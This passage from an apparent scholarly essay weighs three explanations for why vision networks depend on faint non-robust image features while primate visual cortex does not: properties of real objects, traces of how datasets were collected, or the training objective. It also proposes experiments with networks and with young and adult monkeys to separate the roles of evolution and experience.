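Noise makes faint patterns harder for primate vision to use but does not clearly rule them out. In the V1 model of Dapello and colleagues, a neuron's average response is 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, the level measured in V1, with a standard deviation of 0.57. A perturbation that raised this rate by 1% would add 0.003 spikes. A later area could detect that change by summing about 31,000 neurons that all responded this way, if their noise were independent, and V1 has far more neurons than that. If their noise is correlated in the same direction as the pattern,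 however, adding more neurons stops helping. The small biases in human judgments suggest that some information gets through.

Primates may have better visual information than networks do. They see objects move, from several angles and at different distances, and a pattern that depends on exact pixel values will rarely persist through such changes. A network that must label still photographs lacks this information, so it benefits from using any pattern that helps predict the label.

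On the second reading, the patterns come from the way people collected and stored the images. Suppose most pictures of frogs in a dataset came from one website, which compressed its files more heavily than others. Traces of the compression would then help predict "frog" in both the training and test images, so they would count as useful non-robust features even though they have nothing to do with frogs.

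Buckner (2020) argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* that the distinction between real features and artefacts needs more thought than it has received. He accepts that networks may detect predictive features that people cannot make sense of. He asks whether such features are proper objects of scientific study or by-products of how the networks process data.

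A pattern that results from a network's processing could still be informative, so calling it an artefact does not settle whether to rely on it. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, is not an object in the scene, but it occurs regularly and carries information about where the light was. A viewer who knows how lenses work can use that information, but others may mistake the flare for a ghost.

Buckner's preprint, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this with an old philosophical problem, the riddle of induction. Any set of observations fits many regularities, and the observations alone do not determine which will continue to hold. Success on test photographs from the same source therefore cannot show that a feature is the right one to rely on in new cases. A feature that seems natural to people may also be the wrong one. Buckner notes that scientists use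 deep networks to predict how proteins fold, a task for which human perception sets no obvious standard.

Buckner's argument leaves a question that experiments could answer, at least about datasets. Experimenters could take the non-robust features of a network trained on ImageNet and test whether they still predict the label in new photographs, taken with other cameras and stored without compression. Features that no longer predicted the label would be artefacts of how the dataset was collected, and the rest would belong either to the objects or to their usual surroundings.

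The third reading attributes the patterns to the training objective. That would fit Li, Wang and colleagues' finding that non-robust features are of little use under other objectives. But changing the objective has not been enough to make networks resemble IT. Among the networks that Linsley and colleagues tested, the ten trained without labels did no better than the rest.

Different readings can be true of different patterns, and all three can be true of the same one. For example, a faint texture may be a real property of fur that survives only in a certain file format, and a network may learn to use it only because it is trained to separate dogs from cats. None of the three readings fits perturbations that exploit the flaws of a single network, since these reflect no regularity in the images.

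### Evolution and experience

Both learning and evolution shape primate IT, so the comparison with networks is not simply between learned and evolved features. Sörensen and colleagues studied how macaque IT changes when monkeys are trained to recognise objects. To predict these changes, they first matched networks to IT sites in untrained monkeys. Even those monkeys had a lifetime of visual experience, so their IT already reflected both inheritance and experience.

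Networks, too, are only partly learned. Researchers choose the architecture, input format and objective before training, and over the years they have kept the designs that scored well on ImageNet. This selection is loosely like evolution, although its criterion is quite different.

The V1 model has a similar ambiguity. Its fixed filters seem like something an animal could inherit, but their properties come from recordings in animals that had already learned to see. The model can therefore show that V1-like processing helps, but not how V1 acquired its properties.

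Networks allow cleaner tests because an experimenter can vary one influence and hold the others constant. One could train the same architecture on ImageNet and on video recorded from a young animal's viewpoint, with and without a fixed V1 model, and measure the normalised sensitivity of single units in all four cases. If video alone brought the units' sensitivity close to that of IT neurons, there would be less need to explain IT's stability by inherited structure. Such a result would show that visual experience could produce this stability, without establishing that it does so in primates.

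Recordings from young monkeys would help test whether an animal's visual experience makes it less sensitive to these patterns. If IT sites in monkeys that had seen very little were already about as steady as those in adults, experience could not be the main cause. If sensitivity fell with age, the result would be harder to interpret, because the eyes and the cortex mature over the same period.

A reward experiment could test whether adult monkeys can learn the faint patterns. Experimenters would add one of two patterns to photographs of many objects. Both patterns would have ε = 3, and each would be designed to drive a unit in a standard network. Only the pattern would indicate which response earned a reward. The experimenters would measure how IT sites responded to the patterns before and after training, and train other monkeys with clearly visible patterns as a control. If the monkeys learned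 the faint patterns and their IT sites became more sensitive to them, primates would be able to use such patterns but normally have no reason to. If monkeys learned only the visible patterns, their learning would be limited by something that adult experience cannot easily change. That limit could be inherited or formed early in life, and the experimenters would have to repeat the training with much younger animals to find out which.
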